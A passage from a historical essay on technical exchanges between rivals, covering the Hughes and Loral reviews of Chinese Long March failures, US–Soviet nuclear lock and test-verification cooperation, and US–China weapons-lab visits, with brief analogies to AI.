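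A shuttle finally docked with the Russian station Mir in June 1995. It used a Russian-built mechanism descended from the one the two teams had tested in 1974, and shuttles later used the same type at the International Space Station. Joint working groups also returned. *History's Highest Stage*, part of NASA's account of the Shuttle–Mir programme, covers these groups and the lifting of Soviet secrecy. NASA (2010), a study of astronauts' experience aboard Soyuz, reviews the safety reports of 1975 and the agency's later assessments of Soyuz for the space station. Planners in 1975 expected an American to come home in a Soyuz only in an emergency, but this later became routine for space station crews.

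## American reviews of Chinese rocket failures, 1995 and 1996

In 1995 and 1996, engineers from two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, told Chinese colleagues what was probably wrong with two Chinese rockets. NASA had not gone that far after the Soviet launch failure of 1975. The US government treated the engineers' advice as unlicensed military assistance, and the settlements totaled $52 million.

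Both rockets belonged to the Long March family, which the state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation sold to foreign customers. A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox investigated the two cases, along with the suspected theft of secrets from American nuclear laboratories. The committee published a declassified report in May 1999.

### A nose cone that failed twice

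On 26 January 1995 a Long March 2E rocket exploded about 50 seconds after launch from Xichang, in south-western China, and destroyed the Hughes-built satellite Apstar 2. Flight International reported that the debris killed six people on the ground. Hughes's engineers immediately suspected the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during the climb, because they blamed it for a very similar failure in December 1992. They concluded that strong winter winds had forced open the seam between its two halves, and that the shell had collapsed and crushed the satellite's fuel tanks, which caught fire.

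The Cox Committee's chapter on Hughes, available on GovInfo, describes how the company handled the first failure. The rocket's designer, Wang Dechen, refused to accept that the fairing was at fault. Bansang Lee, who advised Hughes on its dealings with China, argued that the company would benefit more from letting its Chinese friends "off the hook". In August 1993 the two sides announced together that they had found no design flaws, but that both would improve their products.

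Chinese engineers then added screws and rivets to the fairing instead of stiffening it. Steven Burke, a Hughes engineer, wrote in May 1994 that these were "token changes" that would not prevent another failure. Hughes's chief technologist considered them adequate for the next launch, which succeeded that August in milder winds. Apstar 2 was launched in January 1995 and failed. The chief technologist later said it would have reached orbit if the Chinese had made all the changes he had suggested. Nobody can test that claim, but Hughes had probably identified the fault two years before it killed anyone. The company had also agreed to a public statement that hid the fault.

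Hughes was more insistent the second time. Its specialists worked closely with Chinese engineers for about five months, partly in Beijing, on subjects such as coupled loads analysis, which calculates how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. The joint statement of July 1995 still named two possible causes, one in the fairing and one where the satellite joined the rocket. Flight International reported that insurers found this unsatisfactory.

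Advice that could improve a rocket required a State Department licence. Hughes instead took its findings to the Commerce Department, which had licensed the satellite's export. An official there approved their release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments, which he later admitted was a mistake. No government monitor attended the joint investigation.

### Why the insurers wanted outsiders

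Early on 15 February 1996, the first Long March 3B tipped over before clearing the launch tower, flew roughly level for 22 seconds and hit a hillside. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. According to the Cox Committee's chapter on the crash, available on GovInfo, Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts estimated 100.

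Neither figure is well established. The committee does not explain how anyone arrived at 100, and the official count came from a government that controlled the site. Chinese officials kept the American launch team away from the debris for about 12 hours. They may have been making the area safe, but one Loral employee thought they were removing bodies, and press reports suggested they were searching for the satellite's encryption devices, which Loral never recovered.

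Insurers had by then paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures. Apstar 2 alone was insured for $160 million, according to Furniss. On 14 March 1996 the insurers of the next Hughes satellite told China Great Wall that they would cover its launch only after seeing a final report on the crash and an independent review of it. Loral also needed the findings, because it had to decide by 10 May whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. None of these businesses stood to lose anything if Chinese missiles became more reliable.

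China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president of Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and retired experts from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. He called the group the Independent Review Committee, although China Great Wall had chosen him as chairman and Loral had a satellite waiting to be launched.

The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto, California, in late April and in Beijing on 30 April and 1 May. In *China*, a report for the US Congress on satellite exports, Kan (2003) counts four Chinese participants at the first meeting and 22 at the second. In Beijing the reviewers toured the workshops that assembled and tested the guidance equipment, and commented on quality control. They also spent an evening discussing the failure among themselves in a hotel meeting room. Witnesses told the Cox Committee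 that the Chinese had almost certainly recorded this discussion, and one reviewer admitted that the group had probably said things it would not have said in front of its hosts.

### The reading that stayed flat

Both sides agreed that the fault lay in the inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. The unit contains a platform mounted on several movable frames, and motors turn the frames to keep the platform steady while the rocket tilts. The Chinese investigators thought that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and that its ends had then repeatedly touched and separated. This would explain why the rocket had swung three times, at intervals of a little over seven seconds.

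The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation because engineers had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and a single break that stayed open would be a simpler explanation. The angle sensor on another part of the unit, the follow-up frame, should also have shown the frame moving as the rocket swung, but its reading stayed flat for the whole flight. The Chinese had dismissed the flat reading as bad data. The reviewers asked them to explain it and to test whether the follow-up frame had stopped working.

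Chinese engineers began those tests around 20 May, ten days after receiving the reviewers' report, and finished them a month later. They concluded that gold-aluminium joints inside an amplifier had deteriorated, cutting off current to the follow-up frame's motor. They discarded the other amplifiers from the same batch. By April 1997 they had announced 44 corrective actions, which addressed all the reviewers' recommendations.

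### Two hundred pages by fax

Loral's licences for the Intelsat launch did not cover an investigation of its failure. On 11 April Stephen Bryen, an outside member of the company's security committee, advised sending any report to the State Department first, but nobody told Lim. When the reviewers met, Loral's technology control manager explained that they had no licence but could still ask questions and discuss public information.

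The State Department took a stricter view. Anyone may send a foreigner an encyclopedia article, but an experienced engineer who offers the same article in a technical discussion, to guide a client towards an answer, may be performing a "defense service" that needs a licence. The rule covers such help because an expert's judgement about what matters can be more useful than the facts themselves. Arguably, the reviewers helped most by asking about the flat reading. Loral should have seen the risk, because on 3 April it had proposed to the State Department that its staff would neither comment nor ask questions in any failure analysis after two later launches.

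Nick Yen of Loral, the reviewers' secretary, faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. The full report was about 200 pages long. On the day he sent the final version, Loral's general counsel and export control manager decided that the report should not leave the company. A Defense Department analyst read about the fax in the trade newspaper Space News and called Loral. The government then ordered the work to stop, which cancelled a third round of meetings planned for June.

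### Did the advice help Chinese missiles?

American agencies reached different conclusions about the Loral review.

| Agency and date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The report disclosed no significant missile technology |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | The review could do moderate harm to national security, and very likely led China to the true fault |
| State Department, March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the reliability of this guidance unit |
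| Defense Technology Security Administration, May 1997 | Loral and Hughes committed a serious export violation, which was likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team, July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner. The greatest concern was its exposure to Western methods of diagnosis |

The CIA had looked only at the written report and only at its relevance to missiles, which may explain part of the disagreement.

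Loral maintained in 1998 that the Chinese had found the fault themselves, that it was a "low-tech" matter of a defective solder joint, and that the reviewers had merely agreed. This is partly true. In March 1996, before the review, China Great Wall had listed an open circuit in the follow-up frame among four possible causes, so the reviewers revived an idea the Chinese had already considered and rejected. But by the time of the Beijing meeting the Chinese had settled on the wrong frame, and one reviewer thought that without outside questions they would have persuaded their customers to accept that explanation. The timing of the tests supports that view. The review probably saved China time and possibly a rocket, though China might still have found the fault alone, perhaps after another crash.

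The next dispute was over how much a satellite rocket has in common with a missile. Kan notes that China used the booster of one of its intercontinental missiles in several Long March models. She also cites a CIA comparison of 11 categories of equipment, in which six were the same in rockets and missiles, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles. But China's missiles at the time had no fairings. The interagency team thought China was unlikely to choose the Long March 3B's guidance unit for a future long-range missile, while the Cox Committee's expert thought China could adapt it by making it more rugged. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any help had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally".

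A better method of finding faults is harder to confine to satellite launches than a repair to one part. Replacing a bad amplifier fixes one model of guidance unit, but an engineer who learns to account for every reading, list the rival explanations and devise a test for each can do the same after a failed missile test. This is a clear capability externality, and it would arise again if an AI company taught a rival how to trace a model's failures to their causes.

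Reliability also has direct military value. If better fault-finding raises the number of missiles that would work from 80 in every 100 to 90, the owner gains as many working missiles as it would by buying 12 or 13 more of the old kind. A deputy director of the Beijing institute that designed guidance equipment attended both review meetings, and the Cox Committee thought he had probably passed on what he learnt, though it had no direct evidence of this. The State Department called the Hughes investigation a "tutorial" and judged it more detailed than Loral's, but found the damage hard to quantify.

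In a July 1999 rebuttal of the Cox report, China argued that fairings of the same class had kept flying without reinforcement (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 1999). That is hard to reconcile with the State Department's account, in which Chinese engineers told insurers in October 1995 about extra bolts, a support beam and a frame. China also argued that coupled loads analysis uses a simplified model from which nobody could reconstruct a satellite. That reasonably answers a fear of copied satellites, but the American complaint was mainly that Chinese engineers had learnt things they could use in their rockets.

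Some of the advice had little to do with missiles. The reviewers were very concerned about safety at the launch site but left the details to China Great Wall and its individual customers. Clearing villages before a launch would have protected the people most at risk without revealing anything about guidance systems.

### What the later launches can prove

The Long March 2E made two more flights, in November and December 1995, and both succeeded. Launch crews had also begun to avoid strong high-altitude winds, so these successes are weak evidence that the strengthened fairing worked. Across all its rockets, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of a run that long would have been about 6%. The Long March 3B had flown 117 times by July 2026, with only two complete failures after its first flight.

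Chinese rockets almost certainly became more reliable, but the record can't show how much of the improvement was due to American advice. Chinese engineers made many changes at once, and there is no Chinese rocket programme that went without advice to use as a comparison. Successful satellite launches also don't show that missiles improved.

### Fines and new laws

Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. According to the U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002), about $6 million of this was to improve the company's export controls, and the total was the largest fine an American firm had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of both Loral and Hughes.

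Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled 123 charges in March 2003. The State Department's terms, published by SpaceNews, set a penalty of $32 million, including $12 million for past and future spending on compliance. The charges covered the two reviews and other dealings with China. In a joint statement, also published by SpaceNews, the companies expressed regret and acknowledged that helping a launch operator in this way could aid missile development, but they did not say that it had.

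Congress had already passed a defence law in 1998 that returned satellite export licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999. The law also required the president to certify, before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or launchers. China made no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and October 2003, when Kan was writing. American sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan had also blocked satellite exports since September 2001, so the new licensing rules were not the only cause.

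In April 2011 Congress went further with the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia. It barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Later versions allow an exception if NASA certifies to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no official directly implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment is a condition in annual spending laws, so Congress must keep renewing it. It was still in force in 2025. NASA used the exception in 2023 to let scientists it funds apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

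## Nuclear weapons: locks, test measurements and warhead safety between Washington and Moscow

The American government deliberately told Moscow about a device in its own nuclear weapons more than thirty years before Hughes and Loral got into trouble for advising a rival's engineers without permission. American and Soviet weapons specialists first worked together in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's test sites. In the 1990s they began to discuss warhead safety.

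### A lock that anyone could copy

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), was secret, but his officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the locks, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech. Soviet officials also heard about them at a scientists' conference in 1963 and at a meeting in Chicago.

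An engineer who had only heard of coded locks for nuclear weapons could design one using his own country's switches, without visiting a weapons plant. A tour would have added little and might have exposed the wiring of an American bomb.

Designers can't explain the better locks without explaining a good deal about how the weapon works, because those locks are built deep into it. Suppose a lock has a four-digit code and a thief can try one code every ten seconds. He can try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the lock shuts down permanently after five wrong attempts, his chance of success falls to one in 2,000. But he doesn't need the code if he can run a wire around the lock, and designers bury the lock inside the weapon to prevent that.

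The evidence that the Soviet Union copied the American idea is thin. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, writes that the Soviet weapons in Cuba in October 1962 had no technical safeguards against unauthorised use. During the crisis the Soviet commander there, General Issa Pliev, asked for permission to move warheads closer to their missiles and to prepare tactical missiles for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow refused both. Kramer thinks Soviet leaders learned from the crisis that they needed technical devices as well as strict orders, especially for weapons abroad. They therefore already had a strong reason of their own to want locks two months before McNaughton gave his speech.

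The Soviet Union also kept control of its warheads in East Germany and other allied countries by having special troops guard them in bunkers that local officers could not enter. Kramer warns that the most important documents are in Moscow, where historians had poor access to the archives.

Later testimony suggests that Soviet specialists long relied more on people than on devices. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of weapons scientists and officials from both countries. Rady Ilkaev, of the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, told Hecker that most Russian specialists concluded only after Chernobyl that organisational measures were not enough to keep weapons safe. He added that the Americans were ahead in the technology. Ilkaev was talking about safety in general, so the Soviet Union may well have had some coded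 locks by then. The dates don't establish whether Soviet engineers got the idea from American hints, from the scare in Cuba or from both.

### How a crushed cable measures a bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for many years, though both said they were complying. The United States estimated the power, or yield, of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100, a 150-kiloton test would appear to be between 75 and 300 kilotons.

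Geology was part of the reason American formulas could overestimate Soviet yields. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, and the American formula relied heavily on Nevada explosions. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the formula put the yield at 300 kilotons. The rock under the Soviet sites also carries waves well, so without a correction a legal Soviet test could look like a violation. Known yields from Soviet tests would have helped. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data upon ratification, but the United States had not sought ratification, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

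From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a different method, which required a visit to the test site. Its best version, called CORRTEX, worked like this:

1. Engineers drilled a second hole about 10 metres from the one containing the bomb, and lowered a cable to below the bomb's depth.
2. The explosion sent a shock wave outwards through the rock. Where the wave met the cable, it crushed it and caused a short circuit.
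3. A recorder on the surface repeatedly measured the length of cable still intact, which shrank as the shock wave spread.
4. Analysts used the position of the two holes to calculate how far the wave had travelled at each moment. The more powerful the bomb, the faster the wave moved.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives an empirical formula from Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, which simplifies to:

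R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

Here R is the distance the wave has travelled in metres, W is the yield in kilotons, and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the wave has travelled 14.1 metres from a 100-kiloton bomb and 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton bomb. If the visitors are wrong by one metre about where their cable lies, their estimate will therefore be wrong by about 50 kilotons. The formula holds only for certain kinds of rock and for a very short time, from roughly 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds after the explosion for a 150-kiloton bomb.

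American officials expected the cable method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. Lamb thought seismic methods could do equally well once calibrated there. The cable may therefore have been most useful for measuring one or two explosions precisely, so that seismologists could correct their estimates of all the others.

### What the hosts feared from a cable

A foreign team working 10 metres from a bomb might learn more than its yield. Some ways of measuring an explosion plainly reveal too much. For example, chemists analysing the radioactive debris may need to know something about the bomb's design, and they can learn more about it from the debris. The Reagan administration maintained that the cable method did not endanger design secrets.

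A nuclear explosion emits an electromagnetic pulse, and the American recorder started its clock when the pulse arrived in the cable. Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, told Hecker that the Soviet side feared the Americans might extract sensitive information from the pulse. At first the Soviet specialists could hardly explain their concern without giving away a secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which the Americans did not need to measure the yield. This was better than a promise not to look, because the American equipment no longer received the information that worried the Soviet side.

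The American and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to design a Joint Verification Experiment, according to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988). In January 1988 American scientists visited the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. They wanted to demonstrate the CORRTEX method, but Soviet officials and many American specialists thought seismic methods were good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification*. The experiment let both sides compare the two methods on the same explosions.

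American transport aircraft began carrying equipment to Semipalatinsk that spring, before the two governments formally agreed on the experiment at the Moscow summit. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen securing 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment. The Soviet hosts even invited the Americans to drill the cable hole with their own rig. Who drilled the hole mattered because an error of one metre can change the yield estimate by 50 kilotons.

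Specialists from both countries measured the first test, in Nevada on 17 August, and the second, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million. The test's only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment.

On the day of the second test, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library text). Nobody could have properly analysed the results by then. The experiment still helped the two sides agree on detailed rules for checking the treaty, and the US Senate consented to ratification in September 1990.

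Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the main obstacle. They attribute most of the delay to a disagreement in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. President Carter preferred to seek a complete ban, while the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits and had little reason to hurry. If they are right, the visits removed an excuse for delay as well as a technical problem.

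Avrorin considered trust the most important result. He said the two sides had learnt to work together on matters that bordered on secret. Rodion Voznyuk, a colleague at Snezhinsk, had expected the experiment to be a one-off that people would soon forget, but it led to further cooperation.

### Two years of talks before a treaty

In December 1992 Russian specialists visited two American weapons laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, to discuss storing material from dismantled warheads. During the visit, they asked for a separate talk about dismantling the warheads themselves. They said the work was on schedule but that problems might slow it. Ilkaev listed several subjects on which the Americans might help, and warned that both sides would have to manage any cooperation carefully.

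Paul White of Los Alamos thought this was an unprecedented opportunity, but Washington did not immediately answer his report. While they waited, the laboratories held unclassified workshops with the State Department's approval. When six Americans arrived in Yekaterinburg in July 1993 for the first preparatory meeting, their hosts greeted them at the top of the stairs with a cry of "Colleagues!" By the end of September, the laboratories had started 40 small joint projects worth $500,000.

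This lab-to-lab exchange prepared the way for a state-to-state one. Russia presented a draft agreement in October 1993, and the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994. It came into force in June 1995.

The US and Russian governments' *The Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) covered safety during the dismantling of warheads, protecting warheads "through external means", and deciding what information about warhead design was safe to publish. Specialists could exchange only unclassified information, but if the sender marked it as sensitive, the other side had to restrict who saw it. A committee from both countries' energy and defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus, so either country could block a topic.

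The scientists also limited what they shared. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory sorted information into what the scientists could never exchange, what they could tell only each other, and what they could tell anyone. Before Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapons designer, lectured at Sandia, his minister told him to explain broad approaches but not details.

### From armoured railway cars to a useful solvent

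Much of the practical help to Russia was equipment used around warheads, including protective covers, railway cars and tools for emergency teams, provided partly through a wider American aid programme. The specialists also discussed lightning, forest fires near nuclear sites and employees who might turn to terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, they carried out more than 36 counterterrorism projects, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

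The clearest sign of adoption involved AMIS, a system that Russian institutes and companies developed to monitor a warhead inside its container, during storage or on the road. Sandia tested AMIS, and Sandia's Russian counterpart, an institute in Moscow, tested a similar American system. According to Andrey Sviridov, who worked on the project, some of the technology went into use at Defence Ministry sites after trials with the Russian military. His statement is the only evidence for this, but there is even less evidence that the railway delegations of the 1970s led to adoption.

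In June 2000 an American delegation went to Sarov for a workshop on dismantling warheads safely. High explosive can stick to other parts of a warhead, and specialists from the Livermore laboratory described how they removed it with a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". The technique was probably the most valuable piece of safety knowledge the exchange produced. But the workshop was the only one on dismantling in the agreement's first five years, even though dismantling was the subject the Russians had raised in 1992.

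American officials were less willing to share knowledge that could improve weapons capabilities. Russian officials believed that the US energy secretary had promised them modern high-speed computers, which could also have helped with weapons research. The State and Commerce Departments blocked the transfer, which remained a source of tension for years.

Yuri Barmakov, who directed the Moscow institute, admitted that his staff were at first motivated by both curiosity and "materialistic interest". Even small American contracts helped greatly in the Russia of the early 1990s. As the institute's finances improved, their interest shifted to the science, but by then the programme was slowing down.

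### Why the warhead exchange ended

Ding dates the exchange from 1994 to 2007. Hecker's participants say it expired in 2005, which fits a five-year agreement that took effect in 1995 and that the two countries renewed in 2000. Jose Saloio of Sandia says that the exchange had no new projects by 2006 and that the laboratories finished the remaining work by 2009.

Several participants blame the 2000 renewal, in which the governments added cooperation on warhead dismantlement in deliberately ambiguous language. The programme then gained more money, laboratories that did not make weapons, and projects on arms control. Many of these projects dealt with transparency, or how one country could prove to another that it had taken a warhead apart. This is difficult to discuss without describing the warhead. Russian authorities refused to allow joint computer modelling of dismantling, and in 2003 officials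 told the Snezhinsk laboratory not to sign new contracts. The specialists developed techniques for transparent dismantling, but neither government has put them to practical use.

Legal terms were another obstacle. In 2006 the United States proposed new documents on intellectual property and liability for damage. The original agreement already barred a country that used the other's advice from suing over the results, but the Americans evidently wanted more protection. The two sides spent a long time on the wording and had no legal basis for new contracts in the meantime. A similar dispute over claims nearly ended American aviation help to China in 2009.

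Security services and cooler relations probably contributed too. Roger Hagengruber, who started Sandia's programme, also blamed American officials and companies that wasted money or exploited the Russians for profit. No single explanation is enough, but the loss of focus is the best supported, because participants from both countries describe it. Vorontsova thought the programme had exhausted the aims of the 1990s.

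### Ding's theory of what rivals can share

Ding compares simple nuclear safety devices to seat belts and complex ones to automatic braking. In this theory, a donor can share a simple device, such as the early permissive action links (PALs), by passing on the idea. Sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, and because the device is also part of the weapon, a careless explanation can give away secrets. Engineers who already know and trust each other are more likely to work out what they can safely say.

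His main cases fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Few established ties between specialists | Established ties and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple device | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case |
| Complex device | China, 1990s, and Pakistan, early 2000s: not shared | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

The warhead exchange fits Ding's account less neatly than the table suggests. The agreement excluded classified information and partly covered protection outside the weapon, such as containers and armoured railway cars. These may be hard to design, but they don't reveal how to build a bomb. Even the solvent was simple in Ding's sense, since an American could have named it in a sentence.

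But the story of the solvent also supports his theory. The Russians first had to be willing to discuss a problem with their own warheads, and the Americans had to realise that their solution was worth mentioning. Trust helped the specialists work out what to ask, even though they needed no long apprenticeship to use the answer. As with the sapphire crystals in Moscow and Glasgow, one side can fail to share a useful fact because nobody knows to ask for it.

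The Joint Verification Experiment is a harder case for Ding's theory. The method was complicated, but the weapons scientists had not worked together before, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They could still carry it out because the visitors brought their own equipment and specialists. The Soviet hosts had to agree to the measurement, but they did not have to learn how to build or operate CORRTEX. The experiment doesn't refute the theory, which concerns giving a rival a safety device, but it does show that visitors can use a complex method at a rival's site before they have years of trust.

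### Motive, political cost and law

A simpler explanation is that the United States helped when it was most afraid. In the early 1990s the Soviet collapse left thousands of warheads to move and dismantle, and the people guarding them were short of money. Both governments feared accidents and theft. China and Pakistan had far fewer weapons, and concern that help might make Pakistan's weapons readier for use counted against giving it. Motive therefore explains much of the difference between Russia and Pakistan, but not the form of the help. In 1962 the United States was acutely afraid of an unauthorised Soviet launch, yet it offered an idea rather than a team of engineers.

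Political risk also fits the cases fairly well. In the 1990s a president could present help to Russia as part of ending the Cold War. Help to China was harder to defend after the killings in Beijing in 1989, and harder still after the Cox Committee's report ten years later. In the Soviet case of 1962, a speech about locks carried little political risk even in the year of the Cuban crisis, because it required no Soviet delegation and no American engineers in Moscow. Simplicity and low political risk tend to go together, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

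The law accounts for some of the differences between these cases but not others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. It recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan, so American lawyers could object to giving Pakistan any device that belongs inside a bomb. The treaty doesn't account for why Russia got help and China, which asked for PALs, did not. American secrecy law, which applied to all the cases, restricts information about weapon design, so it also makes a complex lock harder to share than a simple one.

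Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. A factor assigned by coin toss would match all four outcomes one time in 16, and someone who tried ten such factors would have a nearly even chance of finding at least one that matched. Ding's theory is more credible than a randomly assigned factor because it describes how the process works, and Collins's sapphire study independently supports the part about tacit knowledge. But the United States was the donor in every case, and the Russian case combined trust with a strong motive, a friendly government and American money.

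It is also uncertain whether trust between the specialists led to government cooperation or resulted from it. Trust made the warhead agreement easier to negotiate, but much of that trust came from visits that the governments had already allowed. Ilkaev attributed the fast start partly to approval from the countries' top leaders, which removed most bureaucratic difficulties. When that support weakened, the specialists still trusted each other, but they could no longer sign contracts.

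The theory is most useful as a warning about complex devices. If a donor can't explain a safety method without explaining the weapon, friendly relations between engineers will help only until the discussion reaches secret information. For AI, RAND suggests that rivals might do better to avoid technical methods and discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. But the most useful help may involve those technical methods. The Russians, for example, had wanted to talk about taking warheads apart, and it took more than seven years to arrange a workshop on it.

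## American and Chinese nuclear laboratories since 1978

American and Chinese weapons specialists began meeting in the late 1970s, although the Americans did not always know whom they were talking to. Ding's theory, however, puts China among the countries whose specialists had few ties with American ones.

In the summer of 1978 a Chinese delegation of 12 toured six American laboratories, stopping at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 July. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the visitors were mainly interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk on the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang was also close to the founders of China's nuclear weapons programme.

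The United States and China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. On 31 January, President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science agreement, which Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, describes as one of the first agreements between the two countries. At a Washington reception around that time, Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, had dinner with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb, and when Wang asked about his interests, he said "defense science".

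Yang then invited Agnew, who lectured at Fudan in 1980. Agnew was by then running the company General Atomics. He agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in China's north-western desert. Yang arranged the visit, and Agnew went in 1982 as a private citizen.

### What the Americans brought back from Lop Nur

Agnew walked through the tunnels and watched the drilling. In an interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he recalled telling his hosts that he was interested in geology and taking home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. American seismologists needed to know the type of rock to estimate the yields of Chinese tests, as they did for Soviet tests. He also asked the people he met to write down their names and where they had studied, which later helped American analysts follow their work. But he paid little attention to the buildings,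 and could not identify them when analysts showed him satellite photographs.

Five more Americans went to Lop Nur in June 1990. John Hopkins had led nuclear testing at Los Alamos, and his wife Adele was a plutonium chemist. The other three, Terry Hawkins, Danny Stillman and Robert Daniel, worked in intelligence. Their hosts knew this, and at dinner they teased Daniel by asking him to explain his job. When Adele Hopkins remarked in her hotel room that she would like some iced water, a man knocked two minutes later with a glass on a tray. John Hopkins and Hawkins describe the trip in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020).

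The hosts let the visitors walk through a tunnel at the site to the place where a bomb would explode. A general noticed Hawkins counting his paces and offered to tell him the tunnel's length. The length was a clue to the yield, because engineers bury bigger bombs further from the open air. For vertical shafts in the local granite, Chinese engineers used a depth in metres of about 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, so a shaft 560 metres deep would suit a bomb of about 100 kilotons. Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that what the visitors learnt about the tunnels and the geology later improved American estimates of Chinese yields.

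Hopkins also counted the cables coming out of the shafts and found about as many as in Nevada. However, the Chinese took about a year to drill a shaft, while the Americans took a few months at most. He and Hawkins concluded that Chinese weapons engineering was far behind their own but that the physics was not. Their hosts showed them sites that American intelligence had not known about.

*The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that Stillman made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999 and collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapons scientists. When he tried to publish a book about the trips, the CIA objected to about 15% of it, according to FAS.

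### Why the hosts opened so much

Hopkins and Hawkins thought China's main purpose in hosting the visits was deterrence. China had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980, so foreigners could no longer see much of what it was doing. If the Americans didn't know how good Chinese weapons were, those weapons would deter them less. General Vuillemin's German hosts had a similar aim in 1938, but they put on a display, whereas the Chinese let experts pace out the tunnels and suggested questions when the visitors failed to ask the right ones.

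Hecker believes China mainly wanted to learn how American institutions trained scientists and organised research. In October 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, who ran a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of its brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some. Rosen persuaded Washington to agree, and Chinese physicists came to work at his accelerator, where the research was unclassified.

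These motives are compatible, since showing competence also makes a country a more attractive partner. In 1990 the Chinese hosts proposed joint research on the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, but the Americans declined.

The Chinese already knew a great deal about American weapons, and Agnew thought most of it came from publications. They told Hopkins that they lowered their bombs down the shaft on a drill pipe, as Livermore did, rather than on cables, as Los Alamos did. But they could misunderstand what they read. Chinese scientists once asked Agnew for the formula of "skinny steel". They had found the phrase in a laboratory bulletin about a skinny steel tower and taken it for a special alloy.

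Hecker writes that facts about a particular weapon soon go out of date, while knowing how to do the research could last forever. This complicates his defence of the exchanges because, if he is right, what Chinese scientists learnt openly in America may have strengthened China's weapons programme more than a stolen design would have. He says much of this learning came through people who studied or worked at American universities and then went home, so the laboratory visits probably account for only part of it.

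### The visits of 1994

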